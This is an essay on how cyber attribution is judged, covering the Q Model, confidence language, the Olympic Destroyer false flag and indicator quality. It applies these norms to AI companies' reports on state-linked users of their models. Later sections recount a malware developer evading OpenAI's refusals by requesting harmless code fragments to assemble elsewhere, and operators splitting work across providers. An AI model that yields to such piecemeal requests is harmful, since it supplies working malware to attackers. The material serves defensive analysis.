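# AI companies' claims about state hackers, judged by the norms of cyber attribution

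## How do analysts decide that a state is behind a cyber operation?

AI companies now publish reports accusing government-backed hackers of misusing their models, as Anthropic did in November 2025 with a group that it tied to the Chinese state. Outsiders cannot see the account records behind such an accusation, so they have to judge its credibility from the published text alone.

AI companies' claims about state hackers can be judged against an older practice called cyber threat intelligence. Security firms and intelligence agencies have tracked hackers for decades, and they were naming governments long before any AI company did. The central task is attribution, which means judging who carried out or ordered a cyber operation. It is hard because hackers work through other people's computers, don't show whom they work for, and leave traces (code, network addresses, login times) that somebody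 else could have produced.

### Machine, person, government

"Who did it?" can mean several things, which Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes with an invented case. An intruder takes control of a US Department of Defense computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is eighty-four. Her computer is controlled from another one in Greece, where George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime gang, sits at the keyboard. Two weeks earlier, Sergey, who runs the gang, had dinner with his friend Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service, the FSB. Ivan complained about some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but the two did not talk about hacking.

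Investigators find the machine mostly by examining technical records. They take a network address from logs in San Francisco and trace it to an internet provider. The provider can identify the customer, Karen, if it has kept its own logs long enough. A search of her computer may then turn up malicious software that keeps contacting an address in Greece. The investigation can fail at any of these steps. If Karen had lived in Brazil, the investigators might have needed Brazil's permission to search her computer.

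Tracing an attack to George's computer does not prove that George carried it out, because a thief could have stolen his login. Lin compares this to a fatal road accident in which the police may know whose car it was but not who was driving. To identify the person, investigators need evidence from another source. In Lin's story, a US agency has infiltrated a Chinese online forum, where it finds George asking about security at the San Francisco site eight days before the attack.

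Even after analysts identify George, they still have to decide whom to blame. They could hold China responsible because he is its citizen, Greece because he was there, the gang because he belonged to it, or Russia because of the dinner. Lin thinks each answer is plausible, and that choosing among them takes political and legal judgement as well as facts, since the question is now about motive and intent. He contrasts this with a missile fired from a warship. States answer for their armed forces, warships carry national markings, and a government that says the captain went rogue has to show that he did. There is no similar agreed convention for a gang member in Greece.

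The wording of an accusation therefore matters. "Originating in China" is a claim about machines or people, while "state-sponsored" means that a government directed or paid for the operation. A company can find many Chinese addresses and Chinese-language messages without having any evidence of who gave the order. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in establishing the government's role. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* says that the most advanced states no longer struggle to identify the machines, but still struggle to identify the people, organisations or states that are legally responsible. The think tank ORF America likewise wrote in 2023 that the uncertainty now mainly concerns the link between perpetrators and the government they work for.

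Lin's real example of an attempt at all the steps is a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant on a group it called APT1. Mandiant's evidence about the machines was blocks of addresses assigned to providers in Shanghai, and remote-control software that in most cases ran with a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It linked the activity to people through online personas, though it was much less sure of their real names. To identify the sponsor, it compared the group with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army and found a similar mission, similar resources and the same part of the city. It also had a memo in which a state-owned telecoms company described special fibre-optic lines provided for the unit in the name of national defence. Mandiant asserted high confidence, but it also spelled out the alternative so that readers can see how unlikely it is. Some other secret, well-funded organisation of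 Chinese speakers would have to have been doing the same work for years right outside the unit's gates.

### The Q Model

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives an influential account of how analysts use the traces of an operation to identify its sponsor. Rid and Buchanan, then at King's College London, drew on interviews with analysts in companies and government. They call their model the Q Model, mainly because it consists of questions. They deliberately avoided a checklist because the analysts they consulted distrusted fixed sequences. Practitioners still use the model's three levels. For example, Zeltser builds a working method on them in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*.

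On the tactical level, analysts ask how the intrusion worked. They usually start from an indicator of compromise, a technical trace such as a domain name, a network address or a file hash (a short string computed from a file and used to identify it). Then they ask how the intruder got in, what the intruder was after, and whether anyone has seen the same servers or code before. They also look for clues in the intruders' working hours and language. In a 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers, US prosecutors described hackers who switched off their control infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched office hours in Shanghai. The Russian security firm Kaspersky found Spanish slang inside a spying tool called Careto. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue useful but concede that they are easy to fake.

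At the operational level, analysts ask what the attack was as a whole and what sort of attacker it required. They consider technical findings alongside political context and build competing hypotheses. This can rule out most suspects, as with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Its makers needed hard-to-get details of the plant's equipment, as well as centrifuges of the same type to test it on. Very few governments could have managed that, and probably no private group could.

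At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials ask who is responsible and why. They weigh the damage and the likely motive, and they are supposed to challenge the conclusions they receive, if necessary by having a second team redo the work.

Analysts become less certain as they move up from technical evidence to questions of motive. Log files can show how an intruder got in, but a motive has to be inferred, and more forensic detail does not make the inference any safer. Rid and Buchanan recommend moving back and forth between levels, so that analysts recheck the logs with a hypothesis about the sponsor in mind and can reject it if they find new evidence against it. Their example of this method working is a 2014 investigation by the security firm CrowdStrike. A researcher there started from an intruder's nickname, "cpyy", and used registration data to connect it to a man called Chen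 Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder named "office", with pictures of military hats and buildings, which the researcher used to locate the Shanghai headquarters of another Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, but they note that two other leading firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas.

The other remedy is a wider "aperture", the range of sources that an investigation can draw on. In Moonlight Maze, an episode that came to light in 1998, spies broke into the Pentagon, NASA and other US bodies. Investigators could tie the breaches to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they added intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can draw on a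 wide enough range of sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, ranks the sources of attribution in a similar order. Court findings, indictments and official US statements come first, in that order. Research by security firms comes second, because firms usually lack access to classified material, and unsupported claims by victims come last, as conjecture. Readers outside the United States may not rank official US statements so high, and a government's own interests can distort its judgment, as a hypothetical case from Rid and Buchanan shows. If Saudi investigators discovered that a few Shia activists inside the country had carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, they might be tempted to assume, without evidence, that Iran had directed the activists.

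For these reasons, Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. Its quality depends on the analysts' skill, the time available and how careful the adversary was. They also argue that attribution "is what states make of it", meaning that governments decide how much money and political capital to spend on a case, largely according to the damage, and when the answer is good enough to act on.

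Governments also choose how much to reveal. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing evidence makes the accuser more credible and helps other potential victims defend themselves. It also improves the attribution, because others can test it and add to it, as several companies and institutes did with Stuxnet. But publication can expose sources and methods, and attackers learn from mistakes they read about. Careto's operators dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report. APT1's activity stopped for 41 days after Mandiant's report and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after the report.

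Jim Richberg, then cyber intelligence manager at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, thought the dilemma was smaller than it looks. In C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018), he argued that an agency can name a culprit with moderate confidence and mention "something about their infrastructure" without giving much away. But when the public evidence is thin, others can reject the attribution. The same article reports that, at an international meeting, a Russian official told the State Department's top cyber official that North Korea was not responsible for an attack, because nobody had provided sufficient evidence.

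### Confidence and probability

Richberg's "moderate confidence" is a technical term. In 2018 his office and the National Intelligence Office for Cyber wrote *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* describes the guide as a collection of best practices with a simple rubric for cases where information is incomplete or contradictory. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the process, which draws on the guide, investigators begin with the attacker's tradecraft (habitual ways of working), the malware, and what the attack did. They look for the infrastructure behind the attack, such as the servers that controlled the malware. They also analyse intent, meaning why someone would pick this victim, and use outside information such as security firms' reports and news coverage. They check their hypotheses against several sources, consider rival theories,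 and attach a confidence level to the result.

Private firms use the same three grades. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts a scale that ODNI had published and gives fuller definitions.

| Level | ODNI's 2018 guide, as the Congressional Research Service gives it | Sophos |
|---|---|---|
| High | Investigators believe it beyond a reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative | Several consistent, high-quality sources; few gaps or assumptions; low potential for deception |
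| Moderate | The evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible | Credible and plausible information that lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher grade |
| Low | The evidence points to an actor, but significant gaps remain | Fragmented, dated or poorly corroborated information, doubtful sources, or many assumptions |

These columns measure slightly different things. The ODNI wording uses courtroom language to describe how firm the conclusion is. Sophos mostly grades the underlying evidence, and adds that a high-confidence judgement may still be wrong. A company that announces "high confidence" without defining it could mean either.

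Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), tells US intelligence analysts to keep probability separate from confidence. Probability is how likely something is, and analysts must express it in fixed terms: "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident, for example, that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Because readers confuse the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

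Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, though. In 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University gave a mock example in which analysts judge that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" but have low confidence in that judgement. The researchers called this nonsensical, because analysts with such poor grounds should not be almost certain. They also found that agencies agreed on the three grades of confidence but not on the criteria for them, that analysts seemed to default to "moderate", and that senior officials who read the assessments were confused. AI companies have inherited this practice from agencies that had not agreed on how to apply it.

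The directive is more useful on what should accompany the grade. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including the chance of deception, and separate what they observed from what they assume. Where an assumption fills an important gap in the evidence, they must state it and explain how the judgement would change if it were false. They must also assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name the evidence that would change their minds. An attribution in this style might read: "Group X very likely carried out the intrusion. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because we observed its servers but not its operators. We assume that no other group rents those servers; if one does, the case is much weaker." These rules don't bind private companies, but a company could follow them.

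### Olympic Destroyer

Deception, which is on the directive's list, is a real concern. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It compromised thousands of computers and disrupted the opening ceremony, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the later US indictment.

Early clues pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Kaspersky compared the part of the Olympic Destroyer malware that destroys files with an older Lazarus program. Both overwrote files with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes, but the older program also renamed and deleted them afterwards, and Kaspersky called the resemblance a weak link. A second match, in the Rich header, looked much stronger. This hidden block of data, found in many Windows programs, records features of the software tools used to build them and can help identify the author.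 Olympic Destroyer's header completely matched known Lazarus components and, in Kaspersky's words as reprinted by Security Affairs, had "zero overlap with any other clean or malicious file" the firm knew. Some of the attackers' habits also fit Lazarus, and Kaspersky tentatively concluded that the group was responsible.

A different kind of evidence cast doubt on the attribution to Lazarus. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* recounts that the firm's staff were investigating at a compromised facility in South Korea when they found that the motive and parts of the attackers' behaviour did not suit Lazarus. They went back to the header, checked its features by hand against the program that contained it, and found that the two did not match. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus sample as a false flag, meaning evidence planted to make an operation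 look like someone else's work.

The most specific technical clue in the case was the fake one. A forger wants to plant exactly the kind of clue that analysts find decisive. The similar wiping code added little support, since anyone who held a Lazarus sample could have imitated both features. Several clues strengthen an attribution only if a forger would have had to fake each of them separately. Motive and behaviour inside a victim's network are harder to copy than a few bytes in a file. Security firms now include this caution in their methods. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* states that a single indicator never counts as attribution and that several may not be enough, because any actor can reuse infrastructure, buy malware or copy lures.

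Exposing the forgery removed one piece of evidence against North Korea but did not identify the attacker. The Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk was too pessimistic when he told reporters that "attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible" (quoted in The Japan Times, *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat*, 2018). Kaspersky had noticed that the attackers used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before, though it left open the question of who was responsible. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, a 2025 paper on attribution methods, credits the eventual identification to the attackers' mistakes, such as reusing infrastructure, and names the culprit as Sandworm, a group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Kaspersky's lead had pointed towards Russian speakers, but to a different group.

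Official accusations did not come until October 2020. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then blamed a GRU unit with "high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports that a US grand jury indicted six GRU officers. The indictment also accuses the hackers of planting the false flag by writing their code to look like the work of Lazarus.

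## What is an accuser expected to publish?

An accuser is customarily expected to publish technical indicators, a name for the group that other analysts can match to their own records, and enough material for other investigators to test the conclusion. Outsiders can't check an accusation without such evidence. Kaspersky, for example, could expose the forged header in Olympic Destroyer because its researchers were able to examine the malware.

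### Indicators

Accusers publish indicators of compromise mainly so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruder. With its 2013 report on APT1, Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators, including domain names, network addresses and hashes of malware from over 40 families. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), points out that Mandiant published the indicators knowing that this would shorten their useful life.

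A detailed recent example is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025). Twenty-three agencies from 13 countries issued this advisory in August, about hackers who had been breaking into telecoms routers and other networks since at least 2021. It lists about ninety network addresses and when the hackers used them. The agencies warn that some may be out of date and that defenders should vet them before blocking any. They also give hashes for four custom file-transfer programs and ready-made rules for detecting the intruders' tools and traffic. They explain that they think one developer wrote two of the programs because the code is structured similarly and the files contain similar folder names. They also say that they often don't know how the hackers first got in.

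The advisory offers much less on who is responsible. The agencies name three Chinese companies and say they supply China's army and its Ministry of State Security. The passage naming the companies gives no evidence for this link and no confidence level, so readers have to take it on trust. The indicators are excellent for defence, but an engineer who finds one of the four programs on a router can conclude only that the same intruders have probably been there, not who pays them.

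The usual example of bad practice is Grizzly Steppe, a report that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI released on 29 December 2016, the day the White House announced sanctions on Russia for interfering in the presidential election. Robert M. Lee, a former US intelligence worker who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, compared the report with the White House's promise that it would help defenders find and block Russian malware. He found that most indicators came without a date, a source or a link to any particular group. Dates matter because an IP address that a spy used in March may belong to a harmless business by December. The report's list of Russian hacking groups also included names of malware and the term "Powershell Backdoor", which describes a type of tool that many unrelated attackers use.

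Companies that followed the government's advice searched their logs and found many matches. Abdollah (2017), in *Cyber experts report 'chasing ghosts' after US warning*, describes one company's match with a Microsoft server for crash reports. Lee told her that every Dragos customer who tried the indicators got alerts, "and all the alerts were bad". Nearly a quarter of the addresses belonged to Tor, a public service for anonymous browsing. In Just Security's *The DHS/FBI Report on Russian Hacking was a Predictable Failure*, Ronald Deibert, director of the research group Citizen Lab, cites another count that put Tor's share above 40 per cent. He also blames one of the addresses for a false alarm about Russian hacking at a Vermont electricity utility.

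A DHS official told CyberScoop that Russian hackers "hide in the noise" by using legitimate addresses, and that some malware receives its orders through Yahoo email. This was a reasonable reply, but those tactics are exactly why defenders needed context. John Hultquist of the security firm FireEye was milder than most critics. In Dark Reading's *DHS-FBI Report Shows Russian Attribution's A Bear*, he said the report had some good indicators, but jumbled together in a way that made them hard to understand. Six weeks later, DHS issued a fuller report, CISA's *Enhanced Analysis of GRIZZLY STEPPE* (2017), which Lee praised.

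Neither Lee nor Deibert doubted that Russia was responsible. Lee called the White House's statement accurate, and Deibert knew of nobody in the field who doubted some connection to Russian intelligence. The quality of the indicators doesn't settle whether an accusation is true, but bad ones waste defenders' time and make the accusation easier for the accused government to attack.

### Names

Hackers reuse code and servers, so analysts often identify them by linking a new incident to earlier ones. A group name refers to this accumulated record. Readers can use the name to look up years of earlier evidence, and rival firms can check that evidence against their own.

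Mandiant, now part of Google, first gives a cluster of seemingly related activity a UNC number, short for "uncategorised", without claiming to know who is behind it. When its analysts know enough about the operator's methods, aims and likely sponsor, they merge the cluster into a known group or create a new one. State-backed spies usually get an APT number ("advanced persistent threat"), while criminals seeking money get a FIN number. This process can be slow. Mandiant used the label UNC2452 for the hackers who reached US government agencies through software from the company SolarWinds in 2020, and merged it into APT29, a Russian group, only in 2022.

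Microsoft labels a developing cluster of activity "Storm" and a number. Once its analysts are highly confident about the actor's origin or identity, they replace this label with a two-word weather name. For state actors, the second word stands for the country: Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. Microsoft is therefore already accusing China when it calls a group "Salt Typhoon" rather than giving it a Storm number.

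Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has gone further and published the minimum evidence it wants at each stage. Kyle Wilhoit and Robert Falcone presented its framework at a conference in September 2025. In *From clusters to actors*, they stress that it should replace guesswork and intuition.

| Level | What the label claims | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity cluster | These events are related | Usually at least two events with shared indicators, methods, victims or timing, and a written reason for grouping them |
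| Temporary threat group | A single actor is behind them | Normally six months of observation, with close analysis of tools, servers and victims |
| Named threat actor | This is a distinct actor whose methods and aims are well understood | High confidence, several reliable sources, and multiple pieces of evidence on each of four subjects: the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims |

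A review board from several research teams examines each promotion. Analysts can move faster if a major incident yields unusually rich data, and they are supposed to wait if the data stay thin or contradictory. They grade each piece of evidence on a scale from 1 ("confirmed") to 5 ("improbable"). A network address starts at 4 because one address can host many unrelated services. An analyst can raise the grade if, for example, the address is written into malware that is contacting it during a live incident. By that standard, a bare list of addresses, which is what much of Grizzly Steppe was, starts as weak evidence.

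The framework requires stronger evidence that a single actor exists than that a government directs it. Unit 42 can tag even an activity cluster "STA", for state-sponsored motivation. Its analysts base the tag on what the intruders seem to want, whom they attack and whether they resemble a known group. None of the published minimums requires direct evidence that a government gave orders or money. This is understandable, since security firms rarely have such evidence, but it means that "state-sponsored" is often an inference from the choice of victims.

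Different firms' names for the same hackers do not match one to one. The group that Kaspersky calls Sofacy is APT28 to Mandiant and Fancy Bear to CrowdStrike, but each firm built its label from its own observations. A company that investigates break-ins may see two sets of malware and record two groups, while an email provider sees one set of phishing accounts and records one group. Both descriptions would be correct for the evidence each company has. Firms also differ in how much overlap they require before merging two clusters. For these reasons, the agencies that issued the August 2025 advisory listed five commercial names for the hackers, including Salt Typhoon, but adopted none of them and warned that the match might be imperfect.

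In a press release of 2 June, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it and Microsoft would map their names for hacking groups to each other. Outsiders had tried this before, mostly by comparing companies' blog posts. According to CrowdStrike, the two firms' own analysts worked through the overlaps together this time, and they had matched more than 80 groups by the announcement. Readers can now look up, for example, that Microsoft's Midnight Blizzard is CrowdStrike's Cozy Bear. Microsoft adds in *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* that Google's Mandiant and Unit 42 would contribute too. The firms kept their separate naming systems, and CrowdStrike doubts that a universal one is possible.

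Mapping one company's names for hacking groups to another's makes claims easier to compare, but it adds little evidence about who sponsors the groups. Two companies can be right that they are watching the same intruders and still make the same mistake about whom the intruders work for. A newcomer's own label, such as Anthropic's GTG numbers, is useful to other analysts only if the company publishes enough detail for them to find the same group in their own data.

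### Corroboration

In 2016 the US Democratic National Committee hired CrowdStrike to investigate a breach of its computer network. CrowdStrike publicly blamed two groups, Fancy Bear and Cozy Bear, and associated them with Russia's military intelligence service and the FSB. It also shared its data with other security firms and with US intelligence agencies. One of the firms, Fidelis Cybersecurity, analysed malware samples from the breach and agreed with CrowdStrike's conclusion.

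Davis and colleagues give an example of what such checks can find. Some of the DNC malware contained a self-deletion function called "seppuku". Symantec had reported in 2015 that code from attacks going back to 2010 contained a function of the same name. The match is modest evidence, because a forger could have copied the name. But Symantec published its report before anyone accused Russia of hacking the DNC, and CrowdStrike could not have influenced it.

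Fidelis's check was only partly independent, because it could test whether the malware resembled the tools of known Russian groups but had to trust CrowdStrike that the samples came from the DNC's computers. The government's confirmation raised a similar doubt. Krebs on Security (2017) reports that the agencies' high confidence puzzled some experts, because neither the FBI nor DHS had examined the DNC's hard drives.

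Intelligence agencies may not need the drives, because they may have intercepted messages or informants. Lee believes that the government did confirm the attribution with its own sources. But when ODNI published its assessment in January 2017, it withheld most of the evidence to protect those sources. The public could see that the agencies agreed with CrowdStrike, but not how much they had relied on its work. Western governments now attribute Cozy Bear to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, so CrowdStrike was apparently wrong about the agency, though right about the country.

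Corroboration is worth most when the second party has evidence of its own. In circular reporting, many people repeat a claim from the same source, which makes it look better supported than it is. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted ISIS propaganda on its social media accounts. Commentators immediately blamed ISIS, largely because of those posts. Two months later FireEye examined the servers, malware and timestamps and traced the attack to APT28, the Russian group. FireEye's technical evidence was a better basis for attribution than the number of commentators who had blamed ISIS.

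Accusations can also come to depend on one source over years. When thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, Symantec connected the malware to Lazarus. People understood this to mean North Korea, because earlier reports had tied Lazarus to that country after the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. Symantec's finding was new evidence that Lazarus had robbed the bank, but not that Lazarus worked for North Korea. If the older link had been wrong, the accusation against North Korea would have been wrong too.

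Governments' joint statements need the same care. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) found that states sometimes support another state's accusation without making their own assessment. The 23 agencies named on the August 2025 advisory therefore did not necessarily each investigate, though CISA (2025) describes the advisory as based on investigations in multiple countries. Unit 42 has a sensible rule for such cases. Its analysts trace news articles back to the original technical report where they can, and they grade information as "confirmed" only when other independent sources support it.

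### How accusers behave in practice

Few accusers do all of this. Davis and colleagues reviewed 19 incidents between 1986 and 2017, chosen for variety and not as a representative sample. They found no standard method for assessing evidence and no universal measure of confidence. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for a 2015 attack on the power grid before the energy ministry had set up its commission of inquiry. The US government, by contrast, had still not officially accused anyone of stealing 21.5 million personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management, although most observers suspected China. Microsoft paid for the study while campaigning for an international attribution body. Davis and colleagues also recommended such a body, but unlike Microsoft, they left governments out of it.

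In a broader and more recent study, Rupp and Paulus compared 164 official accusations against other states: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and six by Japan. All gave some details of the operation, such as its victims or dates, but only some mentioned evidence, and only a few gave a level of confidence or likelihood. Over time, governments referred to evidence slightly more often and tended to be more specific about whom they were accusing.

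Even Deibert, a harsh critic of Grizzly Steppe, accepts that accusers need to protect their intelligence sources. Victims may also not want outsiders to see their trade secrets or learn how badly they were hit. Publication can also spoil an ongoing investigation. The August 2025 advisory describes hackers who break into mail servers and administrators' accounts to find out whether anyone has noticed them, and who may entrench themselves elsewhere if defenders act too early. These reasons can excuse withholding a server log or a victim's name, but they are a much weaker excuse for omitting the confidence level, which Richberg thought an agency could state without revealing much.

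Security companies also have a commercial motive to publish quickly, perhaps before the evidence is strong enough, because a dramatic accusation is good marketing. Their competitors may gain by rejecting the finding, which makes their criticism harder to judge as well. Deibert complains that firms keep their best material for paying clients, while the public gets "glossy brochures, fancy codenames, partial glimpses, and sales pitches".

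National ties may also affect which attacks a company exposes. Journalists accused Kaspersky, a Russian company, of overlooking suspected Russian attacks. FireEye took money from the CIA's investment fund, and its chief executive expressed reservations about exposing operations backed by the United States. These examples don't show that any particular report was wrong, but when a company accuses only its own government's rivals, confirmation from a firm in another country is stronger evidence than confirmation from one in the same country.

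The expectations about indicators, names and corroboration are therefore customs, and compliance is uneven. It is fairer to compare AI companies with the better work of private firms than with an ideal that the US government itself often misses. Mandiant published thousands of indicators and spelled out the rival explanation for its evidence, but Jeffrey Carr, the head of another security firm, still complained that it had not properly ruled out other culprits. CrowdStrike gave competitors the data they needed to check its conclusion about the DNC. Neither firm had to reveal a secret informant to do this. An AI company that keeps its detection methods private behaves much as security firms do, but one that names a government without publishing any indicators, confidence level or material for peers to examine falls well below the standard Mandiant met in 2013.

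## What can an AI company learn about a user's government ties?

An AI company can read what a suspected state hacker typed, including drafts and questions that no victim sees. Once the user copies the answer and leaves, the company usually cannot follow the operation. A security firm called in after a break-in can examine the victim's machines and the malware on them, but not the planning.

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published threat reports since February 2024. It has experienced investigators. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, is a former global lead of threat intelligence at Meta, according to *Event Replay* (2025), OpenAI's page for a talk about this work.

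### Inside the account

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Language, tasks, targets, drafts of the user's own reports | Users boast and lie, and a request doesn't prove that anyone acted on the answer |
| Uploaded files | Plans, work reports, code from elsewhere | The user may have copied or forged the file |
| Account and payment details | Email address, name on the bill | Users can give false names or buy accounts from others |
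| Connection addresses | Country or network | A VPN, a service that relays traffic, hides the real address |
| Times of use | Working hours, likely time zone | Several countries share each time zone |

Payment records may show very little about a user's government ties. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices in a Western name, from April and May 2026, for basic subscriptions at a little over €20 each. The investigators connected the invoices to Artur Tevosyan, a key figure in the Central African Republic for Politology, an influence network that they say is controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. If OpenAI and Anthropic had looked only at the invoices, they would have seen an ordinary customer.

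Working hours and language can be just as ambiguous. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers a group of accounts whose users wrote in Korean, kept hours that matched the time zones UTC+8 and UTC+9, and worked on malware. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described. OpenAI considered this consistent with North Korean hackers but made no attribution. That was reasonable, since South Koreans also speak Korean and share a time zone with North Korea, so the case for North Korea rested mostly on the overlap with the campaign Trellix described.

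A model provider doesn't normally see the victim's network, the attacker's other tools or any orders from a sponsor. In another case from October 2025, a Russian-speaking malware developer got around OpenAI's refusals by asking for pieces of code that were harmless on their own, then probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not verify anything that happened off its platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that some users also divide their work between several companies' models, so each provider sees only part of it.

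Microsoft and Google are better placed than companies that only offer AI models, because they also run email and cloud services that hackers attack or use, and Google's Mandiant investigates break-ins for victims. Their large threat intelligence teams can compare what a user asked a model with what an intruder did to a target.

The first joint disclosure by Microsoft and OpenAI, in February 2024, showed this difference. OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups, which were identified by Microsoft's names for them: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon (China), Crimson Sandstorm (Iran), Emerald Sleet (North Korea) and Forest Blizzard (Russia). Analysts had linked Forest Blizzard, which Kaspersky calls Sofacy, to Russia long before ChatGPT existed. The account records only added what the group's members had asked a chatbot.

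Google's January 2025 report on misuse of its Gemini models also started with government-backed groups its analysts already tracked. In November 2025, Google described malware that the same Russian group had used against Ukraine. The malware sent its requests to a Chinese open-weight model hosted by another company, so Gemini's account records would not have revealed it. Google's analysts knew about it because they study malware as well as prompts.

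### "Likely originated in China"

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) shows how investigators use account records to infer which country an operation comes from. It covers two groups of accounts that posted propaganda rather than hacking computers, but the problem of attribution is the same. Both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and used VPNs, which a user in China would need because OpenAI blocks access from there. But many people outside China also write Simplified Chinese and use VPNs, so the content of the prompts and files is more informative.

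The operators of the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign posed as Americans on X and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for insults directed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but the model refused to write personal attacks. They had it edit their work reports and uploaded another report on how to influence public opinion and how to set up accounts that social media platforms would not detect. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely originated in China" and that the operators were likely a social media team at a private technology company working for provincial governments.

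The work reports are good evidence that posting propaganda was somebody's job. The link to a company and its clients is harder to check, because OpenAI names neither and doesn't explain which document led to them. OpenAI also doesn't claim that a provincial government ordered the posts about data centres. The campaign was state-sponsored if one did, even though a private firm ran it, but not if the firm was acting for another client.

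In the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, the users generated comments and cartoons criticising US trade and technology policy, and specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. They also asked for risk assessments of public opinion about protests, school bullying, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. OpenAI thought the vocabulary of these assessment requests was typical of people associated with China's public security system. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments, and told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China.

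OpenAI inferred that the accounts were likely supporting activities aligned with the Communist Party's interests, but "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". That caution was justified, because a contractor who writes reports for the police, or a salesman seeking that work, would use the same vocabulary as a police officer. Even an unpaid nationalist's activities could be "aligned with" the Party's interests.

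OpenAI was a target in this case. Its investigators connected "Tech and Tariffs" to a network of X accounts whose supposed owners falsely complained that somebody had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not establish the connection from its private records alone. It relied largely on behaviour that anyone could observe on X. Accounts in the network repeatedly reposted the campaign's accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other.

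OpenAI also had a policy interest in the subject, because it needs data centres. In the report, it calls AI infrastructure a foundation of US technological leadership and says it advances its mission by building "democratic AI". A finding that Chinese operators are behind some of the criticism of data centres is convenient for OpenAI. The finding may still be right, and OpenAI included facts that weaken the political message. It acknowledged that Americans already had concerns about energy prices, found no meaningful spread of the data-centre posts beyond the campaign's own accounts, and gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest of six grades for reach. But outsiders cannot read the prompts, so a second opinion from someone with no stake in data centres would be useful.

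### A phishing case with outside evidence

The best-supported hacking case in OpenAI's October 2025 report involves Chinese-speaking users who wanted phishing emails and help with malware. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a separate page reproducing the case, matches them with a group of intruders that two security firms had also described. Proofpoint calls the group UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls it UTA0388.

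There are two concrete points of overlap. At least one user had registered with ChatGPT under an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Some of the code the users were developing resembled malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick.

The email address is the stronger clue because it appears in two separate records, the ChatGPT registration and the phishing messages, and a chance match is very unlikely. Two people could have shared or traded the email account, but the similar code makes that less plausible. OpenAI didn't publish the address. It says it shared relevant indicators with industry partners, who may be able to repeat the comparison, but ordinary readers have to take OpenAI's word for it.

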